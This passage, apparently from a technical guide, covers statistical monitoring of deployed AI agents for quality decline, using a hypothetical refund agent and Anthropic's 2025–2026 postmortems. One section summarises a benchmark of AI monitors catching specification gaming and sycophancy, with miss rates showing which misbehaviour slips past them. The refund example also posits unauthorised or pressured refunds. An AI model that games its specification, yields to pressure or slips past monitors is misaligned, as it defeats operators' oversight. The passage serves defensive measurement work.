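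For the refund agent, that rate would leave about ten traces a day. If the agent made one unauthorised refund every day, the sample would include one about every three years. A reasonable compromise is to keep the tool calls, token counts and payment records for every run, and the full text for a random sample. Keeping full text only for runs that look suspicious would be cheaper, but then nobody could estimate how many of the other runs were bad.

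### Scoring without an answer key

Once the shop has the traces, it still has to decide which runs succeeded. Many organisations apparently can't do this. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey in which 62% of IT professionals used agents to diagnose outages, but 56% could not measure the quality of the agents' output.

In the benchmark, a program could compare the final database with the correct one, but for a live run the operator has to rely on one or more substitutes for that comparison.

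| Substitute | Delay | Cost | Main bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program that checks the final state | Seconds | Very low | Misses wrong actions that leave consistent records |
| Judge | Seconds to minutes | At least one model call per run | Passes errors that look plausible |
| Human audit of a random sample | Days | Several minutes of staff time per run | Reviewers disagree, and small samples are imprecise |
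| Reopened tickets | Days to weeks | Very low | Misses errors that customers do not notice or that favour them |
| Complaints | Hours to weeks | Low | Over-represents dissatisfied customers, including those the agent rightly refused |

A program can confirm that the customer owned the order, that the refund did not exceed the price and that the ticket is closed. The toaster refund passes all three checks. The benchmark's grader had the correct order number, 1041, so it would have failed the same run.

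A judge could catch the error by noticing that the customer wrote about a kettle and the agent refunded a toaster, but only if it has the contents of the order. If the operator gives it only the conversation, it will read a complaint about a kettle followed by a polite confirmation of a $45 refund, and will probably pass the run.

Judges also cost money. Partnership on AI warned in its 2025 report on real-time failure detection that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent. Srikumar and Nguyen cite Anthropic's finding that real-time classifiers, which check a model's outputs for policy violations, can increase the cost of running the model by over 20%. The refund agent's operator can cut this cost by judging a random 1,000 of the day's 10,000 runs after they finish, which still gives a pass rate accurate to within about 2 percentage points.

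Staff can look up the orders and decide for themselves what the agent should have done. At five minutes per run, auditing 100 runs a day for a week takes 58 hours and measures the success rate to within about 2.4 percentage points. Reviewers need the same written definition of success as the benchmark, and two of them should score some of the same runs because expert reviewers can be inconsistent, as METR's experiment with software maintainers showed. Privacy rules may also limit which traces reviewers can read, as they did at Anthropic in 2025.

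Reopened tickets and complaints depend on the customer noticing a problem and wanting it fixed. The customer with the broken kettle received $7 too much and may never write again, though she probably would have written if the refund had been $7 too little. Over-refunding could therefore become more common while the number of reopened tickets fell.

These events need a different baseline as well. The benchmark's dummy customers never reopen a ticket, so the operator has to take the normal rate from the first weeks of service. It should also count only reopenings within a fixed period, such as seven days after closure. Otherwise, yesterday's runs will look better than last month's because yesterday's customers have had less time to reopen their tickets.

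### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

For a daily success rate, the judge is usually the only substitute that is both fast and able to assess the whole run. Its mistakes distort the rate in a predictable way if they are stable. Suppose the shop's judge passes 95% of good runs and 20% of bad ones. Its sensitivity, the share of good runs that it passes, is 95%. Its specificity, the share of bad runs that it fails, is 80%. The rate it reports is:

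observed rate = (sensitivity × true rate) + ((1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate))

A judge that passes 95% of successful runs and 20% of failed runs will pass 86% of all runs when the true success rate is 88% (0.95 × 88% + 0.20 × 12%). If the true rate falls to 78%, the judge will pass 78.5%. The judge's pass rate falls by only 7.5 points when the true rate falls by 10, because the judge passes some of the additional failed runs.

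Rearranging the equation gives the correction, which epidemiologists also use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For an observed rate of 78.5%, this is (0.785 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.80 − 1), or 0.585 ÷ 0.75, which is 78%.

The stored baseline of 88% came from a program that scored the agent using the correct answers, while the judge would give the same agent 86% on the same kinds of case. Comparing the judge's live score directly with the baseline would show a false drop of 2 points. The operator can either correct the live score or also run the judge on the benchmark and compare the judge's two scores. The second approach avoids the false drop, but real changes will still look a quarter smaller than they are.

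Running the judge over the benchmark also measures the judge's error rates, because the correct verdicts are known. In this example, the judge passed 418 of the 440 good runs and 12 of the 60 bad ones. With only 60 bad runs, the 95% interval for the specificity is wide, from about 70% to 90%. An observed pass rate of 86% could therefore correspond to a true success rate from 86% to 89%, before allowing for any other uncertainty. Judging more successful runs would hardly narrow that range. The operator needs more known failures, which it could collect from old versions of the agent or from past mistakes by staff.

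### When the correction fails

The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1. If the judge passes good and bad runs equally often, this divisor is zero and the judge's scores contain no information about success. If the divisor is only slightly above zero, a small error in the observed rate becomes a large one in the corrected rate. The formula can also give an impossible rate, as it would for the shop's judge if an observed rate of 97% became 103%. That would suggest that the error rates are out of date or the sample was too small.

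The correction can also fail in a more dangerous way, by giving a plausible but wrong number. It assumes that the judge makes mistakes on live runs as often as it did on the runs used to measure its error rates. Suppose an update causes the agent to refund the wrong order in an extra 10% of runs, and the judge, which is given only the conversation, passes 95% of these, the same share as for good runs. The true success rate falls from 88% to 78%, but the operator sees no change, because the observed rate stays at 86% and the corrected rate at 88%.

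A human audit can reveal this if it includes runs that the judge passed. Suppose staff check 200 of the day's passed runs and 200 of its failed ones against the order records. Among the 200 passed runs, they would expect to find about 6 bad ones before the update and about 28 after it.

The same audit gives an estimate of the true rate that doesn't depend on old measurements of the judge:

true rate = (share passed × share of passed runs that are good) + (share failed × share of failed runs that are good)

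Before the update, about 97.2% of the runs the judge passes and 31.4% of those it fails are good, so the estimated share of good runs is (0.86 × 97.2%) + (0.14 × 31.4%), or 88%. With 400 audited runs, this estimate is accurate to within about 2.2 points, compared with 3.2 points if staff had audited 400 runs at random and ignored the judge. An operator who can audit regularly will do better with this method than with a correction based on the benchmark, provided the auditors can recognise a bad run.

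### Measured error rates

The shop's judge is invented, and real ones can be much less accurate. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, tested 22 language models as monitors of other models' misbehaviour. Their benchmark contains 1,505 pairs of responses, or 3,010 in total. The two responses in each pair answer the same request, and only one of them misbehaves. The misbehaviour falls into three groups:

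- breaches of safety rules or permissions, such as insecure code;
- sycophancy and bias, where a misleading cue, such as a user's confident but wrong claim, causes a model to abandon a correct answer;
- specification gaming, where a model exploits a loophole in how someone will score the task instead of doing it properly.

The miss rate is the share of misbehaving responses that a monitor passes, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound responses that it flags. The shop's judge has a miss rate of 20% and a false alarm rate of 5%. Yang and colleagues asked each monitor for either a verdict alone or a verdict with quoted evidence. They report overall results for four representative models.

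| Monitor | Miss rate, verdict only | False alarm rate, verdict only | Miss rate, with evidence | False alarm rate, with evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 32% | 25% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 41% | 13% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 36% | 7% | 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 39% | 20% | 36% |

For three of the four, asking for evidence reduced misses but increased false alarms by 12 to 22 points. Qwen3-14B improved on both measures, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. Across all 22 models, fewer misses tended to go with more false alarms, with a moderate correlation of −0.54.

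When giving a simple verdict, Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best of the four at separating good responses from bad. Its sensitivity and specificity add up to 1.49, so if those rates applied to the refund agent, a true fall of 10 points would appear as a fall of only 4.9 points.

The error rates also varied by type of misbehaviour. When asked for a simple verdict, DeepSeek-V3 missed 1% of breaches of safety rules or permissions, but 33% of cases of sycophancy and bias. Similarly, a shop's judge might catch nearly every refund above the limit but miss many that the agent granted because a customer insisted they were entitled to one. If refunds granted under such pressure became more common, the judge's overall specificity would fall and the correction would overstate the success rate.

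A monitor trained on known failures can miss other kinds. Yang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to recognise insecure code, which cut its miss rate on such code from 59% to zero, with only 3% false alarms. But the trained model missed 86% of specification gaming in code. An operator who trains a judge on last year's refund errors should therefore test it on errors absent from the training data.

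These figures are a poor guide to the error rate of a particular shop's judge. The test responses are answers, code and reasoning, not traces of agents using tools, and the researchers induced much of the misbehaviour with cues inserted into the requests. They also concentrated on models that cost less than $10 per million output tokens, since a monitor has to be cheap enough to run constantly, and stronger models are now available. The results show that an operator can't assume a judge is accurate just because the model is capable, and that the wording of the judge's instructions matters.

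### Changing the judge

Because error rates differ so much, replacing the judge or rewriting its instructions can look like a change in the agent. Suppose the refund agent's true success rate stays at 88% and its judge has the same error rates as Gemini 2.5 Flash in the test. The judge would flag about 42% of runs when asked for a simple verdict and about 62% when required to quote evidence. Switching from the first instruction to the second would lower the reported success rate from 58% to 38%.

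A new judge can also hide a real decline. If the shop replaced its original judge with one that passes 98% of good runs and 40% of bad ones, the reported rate for an unchanged agent would rise from 86% to 91%. If the agent's true rate fell to 78% in the same week, the reported rate would be 85%, and the operator would probably dismiss the 1-point drop from 86% as noise.

Before switching, the operator should have the old and new judges score the same stored traces, including plenty of known failures, and recompute the judge's baseline on the benchmark. This won't catch changes the operator doesn't know about, such as an update by the company that hosts the judge's model. To catch those, the shop can keep a few hundred traces with verdicts that staff have checked and run the judge on them every week. The traces never change, so if the judge's pass rate on them moves by more than its normal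 variation between repeats, the cause is the judge or its settings, not the refund agent.

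## Rerunning the benchmark on the live system

Probe runs are much easier to score than live runs because every task comes with a correct answer. The operator still has to send the probes through the system that customers use and run enough of them to tell a real decline from random variation.

### How a probe works

A nightly probe of the refund agent has five steps:

1. A program creates dummy customers with the orders, payments and vouchers that the 500 test cases require.
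2. It sends the first message of each case through the shop's ordinary chat window, so that the request goes through the same routing, instructions, model and tools as a customer's.
3. It plays the customer for the rest of the conversation. If a language model writes the customer's replies, that model and its instructions must be the same as in the baseline test.
4. The grader scores the run as it did in the baseline test. It stores the result with the time, the agent's version and the route that the request took.
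5. A statistical test compares the night's success rate with the baseline.

The second step is easy to get wrong, because an engineer who runs the cases on a separate test copy of the agent measures that copy rather than the live agent. If the shop releases new versions to customers in stages, or serves its app and its website from different servers, the probes should cover each version and server. Spreading the 500 cases over the day lets some run during busy hours, when timeouts are most likely. The operator should run an extra probe after every planned change and exclude all probe runs from the live metrics.

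### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose 420 of the 500 probes succeed one night, or 84%, against the baseline of 88%. Both figures contain chance variation, so the test needs the standard error of the difference between them:

standard error = √(p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n₂)

Here p₁ and n₁ are the baseline's success rate and number of runs, and p₂ and n₂ are the probe's. For the refund agent, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points. By the usual convention, a difference is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because chance alone produces one that large only 5% of the time. The 4-point fall is 1.8 standard errors, so it isn't significant.

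That formula treats the two sets of cases as unrelated, but the probes repeat the baseline's cases, which removes the task noise. The operator can use this by comparing the results case by case with McNemar's test. Suppose 59 cases that passed in the baseline test now fail and 39 that failed now pass, a net loss of 20. If the agent hadn't changed, each of these 98 cases would have been equally likely to switch in either direction, and the net change would have a standard deviation of √98, or 9.9. A loss of 20 is 2.02 standard deviations, which is just significant.

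Even so, one night's probe would detect a true fall of 4 points only about half the time, because chance can make the observed fall smaller than the true one. The chance of detecting a given fall is called the power of the test. For 80% power, each side of the comparison needs about this many runs:

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5% and 0.84 sets the power at 80%.

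| Fall in success rate | Runs needed on each side |
| --- | --- |
| 88% to 78% | 220 |
| 88% to 84% | 1,200 |
| 88% to 86% | 4,400 |
| 88% to 87% | 17,000 |

Detecting a fall half as large takes roughly four times as many runs. For the refund agent, repeating the same cases and comparing them case by case reduces the number of runs needed by about a fifth, so two passes through the 500 cases on each side would be enough to detect the 4-point fall.

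Extra probes can't make up for a small baseline. The refund agent's baseline came from a single pass, with a run noise of 1.3 points. Even with unlimited probes, the operator could not reliably detect a fall smaller than about 3.7 points, which is 2.8 times that noise. To detect smaller falls, it would have to run the approved version more times before release. If the baseline comes from far more runs than the probe, the operator can treat it as exact and drop the baseline's term from the formula, which roughly halves the number of runs needed.

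### Three verdicts and early stopping

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) builds such tests into a tool for checking whether an agent has become worse after a change. Its main addition is a third verdict, "inconclusive". The operator chooses a minimum success rate, runs the agent repeatedly and calculates a confidence interval. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the minimum and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. If the minimum is 85% and an agent succeeds in 90% of its runs, the interval after 50 runs extends from 79% to 96%, so the result is inconclusive. It is still inconclusive after 100 runs, and the agent passes only after about 200, when the lower end of the interval rises above 85%. The third verdict is useful because operators could otherwise easily mistake "no significant fall" in a small probe for evidence that the agent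 is healthy.

A separate test compares a new version with a baseline. The new version fails if its score falls by a statistically significant amount and the fall is at least as large as a minimum set by the operator. It passes if the fall is not significant and there were enough runs to detect a fall of that minimum size. The minimum prevents alarms about trivial changes, but it also weakens the test. If the true fall is exactly the minimum, the observed fall will be smaller than the minimum about half the time. The test therefore detects at most about half of such falls, however many runs the operator makes, although under Bhardwaj's proof it should detect whatever share the operator chose, such as 90%. An operator who wants to catch 4-point falls should set the minimum well below 4 points.

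AgentAssay can also stop testing early by using Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. Suppose 90% is an acceptable success rate and 80% is not, and the operator tolerates 5% false alarms and 10% misses. The test keeps a running score that starts at zero. Each success subtracts 0.118 and each failure adds 0.693, because a failure is twice as likely at 80% as at 90%, whereas a success is only slightly less likely. The agent passes when the score falls to −2.25 and fails when it rises to 2.89, so it can pass after 20 straight successes or fail after five straight failures. Wald's formulas give an average of about 54 runs whether the true rate is 90% or 80%, compared with about 100 for a fixed-size test.

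Bhardwaj tested the tool on agents for e-commerce, customer support and code generation, using five models and 7,605 runs that cost $227 in total. The main experiment compared several ways of checking an agent.

| Method | New runs per check | Reported saving | Reported power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed number of runs | 100 | None | 0% |
| Sequential test | 22 | 78% | 0% |
| Sequential test with fingerprints | 20 | 80% | 86% |
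| Full system, using stored traces | 0 | 100% | 94% |

A fingerprint is a set of 14 numbers that summarises a trace, including its mix of tools, number of steps, output length and cost. The tool tests whether the average fingerprint has changed, so it can respond to changes in process metrics even when the success rate stays the same.

These savings are a poor guide to what a real operator would save. Every agent in the experiment had a success rate of 100%, so the sequential test always stopped at the earliest possible moment. An agent that fails 12% of its cases would need more runs. The reported power is also hard to interpret, because Bhardwaj did not deliberately make any agent worse. Without a known decline, readers can't tell whether the fingerprints detected real changes or raised false alarms. The power figures in the paper's text also differ from those in its table. The 100% saving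 comes from analysing existing traces, and Bhardwaj acknowledges that testing a new version requires new runs. A probe also requires new runs, because existing traces can't contain a fault that began after they were recorded.

The tool's formulas also assume that runs are independent. A provider that caches answers to identical requests, or updates the model during a test, breaks that assumption. The three verdicts and the sequential test are based on well-established statistics and are worth using, but Bhardwaj's experiments don't show how well the tool detects an agent that has become worse.

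### Three faults that escaped Anthropic's evaluations

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how three faults that made its Claude models give worse answers got past the company's checks in August 2025. Anthropic ordinarily runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, makes spot checks and releases a change to a small group before releasing it to everyone. It runs Claude on three types of hardware and offers it directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services.

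The first began on 5 August, when Anthropic's routing system started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for an upcoming feature, a context window of a million tokens. (The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once.) At first, this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to the way Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

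The routing was also "sticky", so a user's later messages tended to go to the same server as the first. Some users therefore had repeated trouble while others had none, which made their reports seem contradictory. The share of requests affected never exceeded 0.18% on Amazon's service and was below 0.0004% on Google's. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them to a load-balancing change that looked ordinary. It deployed a fix on 4 September. Anthropic was not yet running quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, and it said such evaluations should catch this fault.

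The second fault began on 25 August with a wrong setting on some servers that use Google's TPU chips. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer might contain a Thai or Chinese word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, but only for customers who used Anthropic's own service. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quoted the company's first notice about Opus 4.1, which gave start and end times 56.5 hours apart. Anthropic later added a test for unexpected characters to its release process, which suggests it had no such test before.

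The third fault affected how Claude chooses each token. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random from the likely candidates. In late August, Anthropic rewrote this software and removed an old workaround because its engineers believed they had fixed the underlying problem. The workaround had been hiding a different bug, in the compiler that translates the code into instructions for the chips. This bug sometimes removed the most likely token from consideration.

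Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and thought it might also have affected some requests to Opus 3 and Sonnet 4. The bug was hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. On 4 September, Anthropic undid the change in Haiku 3.5, where it had first observed the bug. User reports about Opus 3 led it to do the same for that model on 12 September.

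A growing number of user complaints in late August prompted the investigation. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and explained that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A coding agent that writes a syntax error may see the error message, correct the line and still pass the test, so the success rate hardly changes while the user waits longer and pays for more tokens. Privacy rules also made it harder for engineers to find the conversations that had gone wrong.

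### How an average hides a fault

Even if Claude had never recovered from a mistake, an average over all requests would have hidden the routing fault at first. Anthropic did not publish the effect on individual requests, so suppose, as an illustration, that a benchmark normally has a 60% success rate and that every run sent to the wrong servers fails. If a share f of runs is misrouted, the overall success rate falls by f × 60 percentage points. The last column of the table assumes that the baseline is known exactly and that the test has 80% power.

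| Share of runs affected | Fall in the overall rate | Runs needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8% | 0.48 points | About 80,000 |
| 5% | 3 points | About 2,100 |
| 16% | 9.6 points | About 200 |

Detecting a fault that affects a twentieth as many runs takes about 400 times as many probes, because the number of probes required is inversely proportional to the square of the fall in the benchmark score. In this example, an operator running 500 probes a day would need more than five months to detect the routing fault at its original size, but the fault became much worse after 24 days.

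Even the last row is optimistic. The share was 16% only in the worst hour, so the operator would have to run the 200 probes within that hour. Sticky routing would also make the probes less informative than 200 independent runs. If the probes came from ten sessions that each stayed on one server, the operator would have sampled the routing only about ten times, so each probe should start a new session.

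Misrouted runs are also unlikely to fail every time. Suppose the fault lowered their success rate from 60% to 50%. With the original 0.8% of runs misrouted, the overall success rate would fall by only 0.08 percentage points, and detecting that drop would take nearly 3 million runs.

### An independent daily tracker

Anthropic's postmortem prompted MarginLab, which is not affiliated with the major model developers, to build a public tracker for Claude Code. Every day the tracker runs 50 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark that turned out to contain many faulty tasks. The benchmark's public tasks span Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. In *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, qwesr123 writes that MarginLab runs the latest release of Claude Code directly. The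 tracker's results therefore reflect changes to the harness as well as to the model.

In January 2026, the tracker was testing Opus 4.5 against a baseline of 58%. On 50 runs, that rate has a standard error of 7 points, so a single day's score had to differ from the baseline by about 14 points to be significant. At the end of the month, MarginLab reported a significant fall to 54% over a longer period, based on 655 runs.

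The alert set off a long argument on the programmers' forum Hacker News, reproduced on the site frontpage. One participant, ofirpress, a co-author of the original SWE-bench, said that MarginLab seemed to run only 50 tasks once a day, which could account for much of the movement in the score. He recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day and averaging the results, and added that random factors such as overloaded servers could also affect the score. Others replied that a tracker should detect overload, because users experience it too.

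His proposal would reduce the daily threshold from 14 points to about 2, but the 1,500 to 3,000 runs a day it requires would be expensive. MarginLab estimated that 50 runs a day would cost $100 to $150 at the normal price per token, though it was using a $200-a-month subscription. At $2 to $3 a run, the larger test would cost $3,000 to $9,000 a day.

An Anthropic engineer who worked on Claude Code confirmed in the discussion that there had been a harness fault, which Anthropic introduced on 26 January and rolled back on 28 January. The fault was probably too brief to explain the whole fall. A drop from 58% to 54% over 655 runs means about 26 extra failures. At 50 runs a day, the fault would have affected 100 to 150 runs, so it would have had to cut their success rate by roughly 18 to 26 points, to between 32% and 40%. A drop that large is possible, but it would probably have exceeded the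 14-point threshold on most of the affected days. The fault may have caused part of the fall, and chance or some other change the rest.

Calling the fall "significant" also overstated the evidence for it. If the 58% baseline is exact, a fall of 4 points on 655 runs is 2.1 standard errors, just over the 1.96 threshold for significance. But the baseline was also measured, and if it came from another 655 runs, the standard error of the difference would be 2.7 points and the fall only 1.5 standard errors.

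These calculations treat every run as a different task. The tracker appears to use the same 50 tasks every day, since MarginLab describes them as a curated subset, so daily scores would vary less than calculated. Suppose the agent has a 90% chance of solving each task in one half of the set and a 26% chance for each task in the other half, which averages 58%. The standard error of a day's score would then be 5.3 points instead of 7, and the daily threshold could be about 10 points instead of 14. With a baseline of equal size, the fall in January would be about 1.9 standard errors, which is close to significant.

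However, a busy server can affect all 50 runs on the same day, so daily scores may vary more than they would if the runs were independent. MarginLab could measure this variation over several weeks when nothing seems to be wrong, rather than guess it.

*Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a later news article, gives the smallest falls that would count as statistically significant: 13.8 points for 50 runs, 4.8 for 350 and 2.3 for 1,400. The tracker would miss a true fall of exactly that size about half the time. To be detected 80% of the time, a true fall has to be about 1.4 times as large, or nearly 20 points for one day's 50 runs. The tracker also records tokens, cost, running time and tool calls, which could reveal a fault from which the agent recovers, such as a syntax error that it has to correct.

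### Three harness faults in spring 2026

The next episode included faults that ordinary probes would not have found, however many were run. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from March and April 2026 to three changes in the harness. The changes affected Claude Code and two related products, but not developers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API.

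On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it acts, from high to medium. At the high setting, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. The change affected users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 who kept the default, as most did. Anthropic's evaluations had shown slightly lower intelligence in return for much shorter waits on most tasks, but the company misjudged whether users would accept this trade. Users complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. An operator who measures a loss with a benchmark still has to decide how large a loss is acceptable.

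The second change, on 26 March, was meant to make resuming an old session faster and cheaper. If a user had been away for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, but a bug made it keep deleting reasoning on every later turn. Claude could still act, but it had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 saw it repeat itself, forget things and choose odd tools. The bug also prevented the system from reusing previously processed text, which probably explains why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

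This bug got through code reviews by people and programs, several kinds of automated test, and everyday use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions left idle for over an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic investigated after users reported problems, took more than a week to find the cause, and released the fix on 10 April.

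On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction limiting the model to 25 words between tool calls and, usually, 100 in the final answer. The change affected Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and the new Opus 4.7. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. After complaints about quality, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the instructions one at a time to measure the effect of each. One evaluation then showed a 3% drop for both Opus models, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

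A drop of that size is hard to detect by routine probing. If it means 3 percentage points on a benchmark with a 60% success rate, detecting it takes about 2,100 runs, even if the baseline is known exactly. At 50 runs a day, that would take six weeks, but the instruction was in use for only four days. The choice of tasks also mattered, since only one of the broader evaluations reportedly showed the drop.

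MarginLab's tracker was running throughout. On 6 April, a user named StanAngeloff wrote in *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates* that Claude's results had got worse, but noted that the tracker's status was "Nominal". The lower default effort and the idle-session bug were both still live that day. The loss from lower effort may have been too small for the tracker to detect. The idle-session bug would not have affected the tracker's probes if, as seems likely, each one started a new session and worked without an hour's break.

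Anthropic again found that the three changes had affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, wrote that the two months of complaints had real causes, in the harness rather than the models.

### Probing each route separately

After the first episode, Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. To find faults like the routing error, an operator should also score each route's probes separately. If the success rate is normally 60% and every run on one route fails, five probes of that route are enough to suspect a fault, because a healthy system would fail all five only 1% of the time. Finding the same fault through the overall average took about 80,000 runs. A milder fault that lowers the route's success rate from 60% to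 50% would take about 190 probes of that route to find, instead of nearly 3 million spread over all traffic.

This only works if the operator knows which routes exist and can choose among them. Anthropic can send a probe to a particular type of server, but the refund agent's operator can't, because it rents its model. That operator can still compare the options it controls, such as the cloud provider, region, account type and time of day. If the provider reports which server or version handled a request, the operator should save that too.

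Three regions, two model versions and two customer channels already make 12 combinations, which would require 2,280 runs at 190 probes each. The operator could run a few probes on every combination each day to catch total failures, and test one or two combinations thoroughly in rotation. Testing many combinations also produces more false alarms by chance, so the operator should repeat the test on any combination that gives a suspicious result.

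### Choosing tests that reveal a broken system

Using tasks that a healthy system almost never fails also reduces the number of probes needed. Anthropic developed evaluations that distinguish more reliably between working and broken versions of its software, though it did not describe them in detail. Its check for unexpected characters is a simple example. An answer to an English question should almost never contain a stray Thai word, so even one such answer is worth investigating.

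Suppose a healthy system always passes a test and a misrouted run always fails it. If 0.8% of runs are misrouted, 200 probes have an 80% chance of producing at least one failure. A benchmark with a normal success rate of 60% needed about 80,000 probes to detect the same fault, because a few extra failures are hard to detect among thousands of ordinary ones. Even if the healthy system failed once in 10,000 runs, 200 probes would raise a false alarm only about 2% of the time.

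An operator can look for such tasks by deliberately breaking a copy of the agent. For the refund agent, the operator might delete part of its instructions, hide the list of recent orders, switch to a weaker model or cut the conversation history in half. The most useful tasks for detecting a particular fault are those that the approved agent nearly always passes and the copy with that fault often fails. Bhardwaj includes a similar method, called mutation testing, which makes small changes to an agent's prompt, tools, model or context and measures how many of the altered agents the test suite detects.

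The kettle and toaster orders would make a good case of this kind. Any fault that removes the list of items or the start of the conversation is likely to make the agent refund the wrong item. The operator should choose the cases using one set of deliberate faults and test them on another, since cases that expose a missing list of items may not detect a weaker model. These cases should supplement the ordinary benchmark, because their success rate doesn't represent the agent's normal work.

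### Probing long and resumed sessions

Adding more runs can't reveal a fault that occurs only in conditions missing from the benchmark. All 500 of the refund agent's test cases might be conversations that finish within a few minutes. If the agent lost the order number whenever a customer returned after an hour, the nightly success rate would stay at 88% even with 500,000 runs.

To find a fault like Anthropic's idle-session bug, a probe has to start a conversation, wait more than an hour, resume it and continue for several turns. The refund agent's dummy customer could give the order number and agree to a partial refund, then return 90 minutes later to ask the agent to finish. If the fault lowered the success rate of resumed conversations from 88% to 48%, about ten such probes would be enough to detect it. These probes require little extra computing, since the agent does nothing during the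 wait. The operator should also compare the probes' token use with that of healthy resumed sessions, because the agent may remember enough to finish the task but use far more tokens doing so.

Very long conversations, a switch from the website to the app, and a tool that times out and then recovers also deserve their own probes. The operator can find conditions to probe by looking for every point at which the software deletes, compresses or reloads information. Claude Code's engineers had chosen its one-hour limit, so someone with access to the design could have planned a test on either side of it.

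### Testing each change before and after release

Anthropic will also have more of its staff use exactly the same version of Claude Code as the public, which reduces the chance that an internal experiment hides a fault. It will run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes the system prompt, and test the effect of individual lines. It will give changes that might reduce intelligence a longer trial and release them gradually.

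A gradual release also keeps the refund agent's old version in service, so the operator can probe both versions on the same day. If the payment service is slow that day, both scores should fall, and the difference between them will mostly come from changes in the new version. The operator still needs the old baseline, because a fault in something both versions share, such as the hosted model, would leave the difference unchanged.

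Anthropic credited users with helping to find the faults in both episodes, and in 2025 it concluded that it needed continuous feedback from them alongside its evaluations. Users had reported specific changes, posted examples that engineers could reproduce, and described problems across many kinds of work, including uses that nobody had thought to test.

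## Comparing real traffic with the baseline

Customers' runs include requests that no probe anticipated, but their success rate can fall without the agent getting worse and can even rise while its performance declines.

### When the mix of cases changes

Suppose the refund agent's shop runs a big voucher promotion, and complex cases rise from 20% to 50% of requests. The success rate drops to (0.5 × 95%) + (0.5 × 60%), or 77.5%, even though the agent handles each kind of case as it did before.

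The opposite error, missing a real decline because the mix of requests has changed, is more dangerous. Suppose a courier loses a lorryload of parcels, and simple cases rise to 95% of requests. In the same week, an update lowers the agent's success rate to 92% on simple cases and 40% on complex ones. The overall rate is then (0.95 × 92%) + (0.05 × 40%), or 89.4%. This rate has gone up even though the agent has become worse at both kinds of case, an effect known as Simpson's paradox.

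The remedy is to reweight the live results to the mix in the baseline:

adjusted success rate = sum over types of (type's share in the baseline × live success rate for that type)

Epidemiologists use the same method to compare death rates in towns whose residents differ in age.

| Period | Simple cases | Success, simple | Success, complex | Raw rate | Adjusted rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
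| Baseline | 80% | 95% | 60% | 88% | 88% |
| Voucher promotion | 50% | 95% | 60% | 77.5% | 88% |
| Lost parcels and bad update | 95% | 92% | 40% | 89.4% | 81.6% |

The adjusted rate doesn't change during the promotion and falls 6.4 points after the update. Few customers had complex cases that week, so the adjusted rate doesn't measure how much harm the update did. To estimate the harm, the operator can apply the live mix to the baseline instead. The approved agent would have solved (0.95 × 95%) + (0.05 × 60%), or 93.25%, of that week's requests, so the update caused about 385 extra failures a day.

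Reweighting makes the result less precise. If the shop scores a random 1,000 runs a day, only 50 are complex after the parcels go missing, and each counts nearly five times as much as a simple one. The adjusted rate then has a standard error of 1.6 points, compared with 1.0 for the raw rate. Scoring 500 simple and 500 complex runs instead would reduce the adjusted rate's standard error to 1.1. Even with the random sample, the fall of 6.4 points is about three times the standard error of the difference, provided the scores are accurate.

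The operator has to sort cases by facts that existed before the agent acted, such as the use of a voucher. If the operator sorted them by the number of tool calls instead, and the agent began to loop on simple cases, the program would relabel those cases as complex, and a fault in the agent would look like a change in the customers.

Cases of the same type can also become harder. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and estimated the value of each task by comparing it with freelance job postings. The average value rose by about 25%, with increases in almost every kind of work. Value isn't the same as difficulty, but if the tasks also became harder, reweighting by kind of work would have missed most of that change. Finer categories reduce this problem but leave fewer runs in each.

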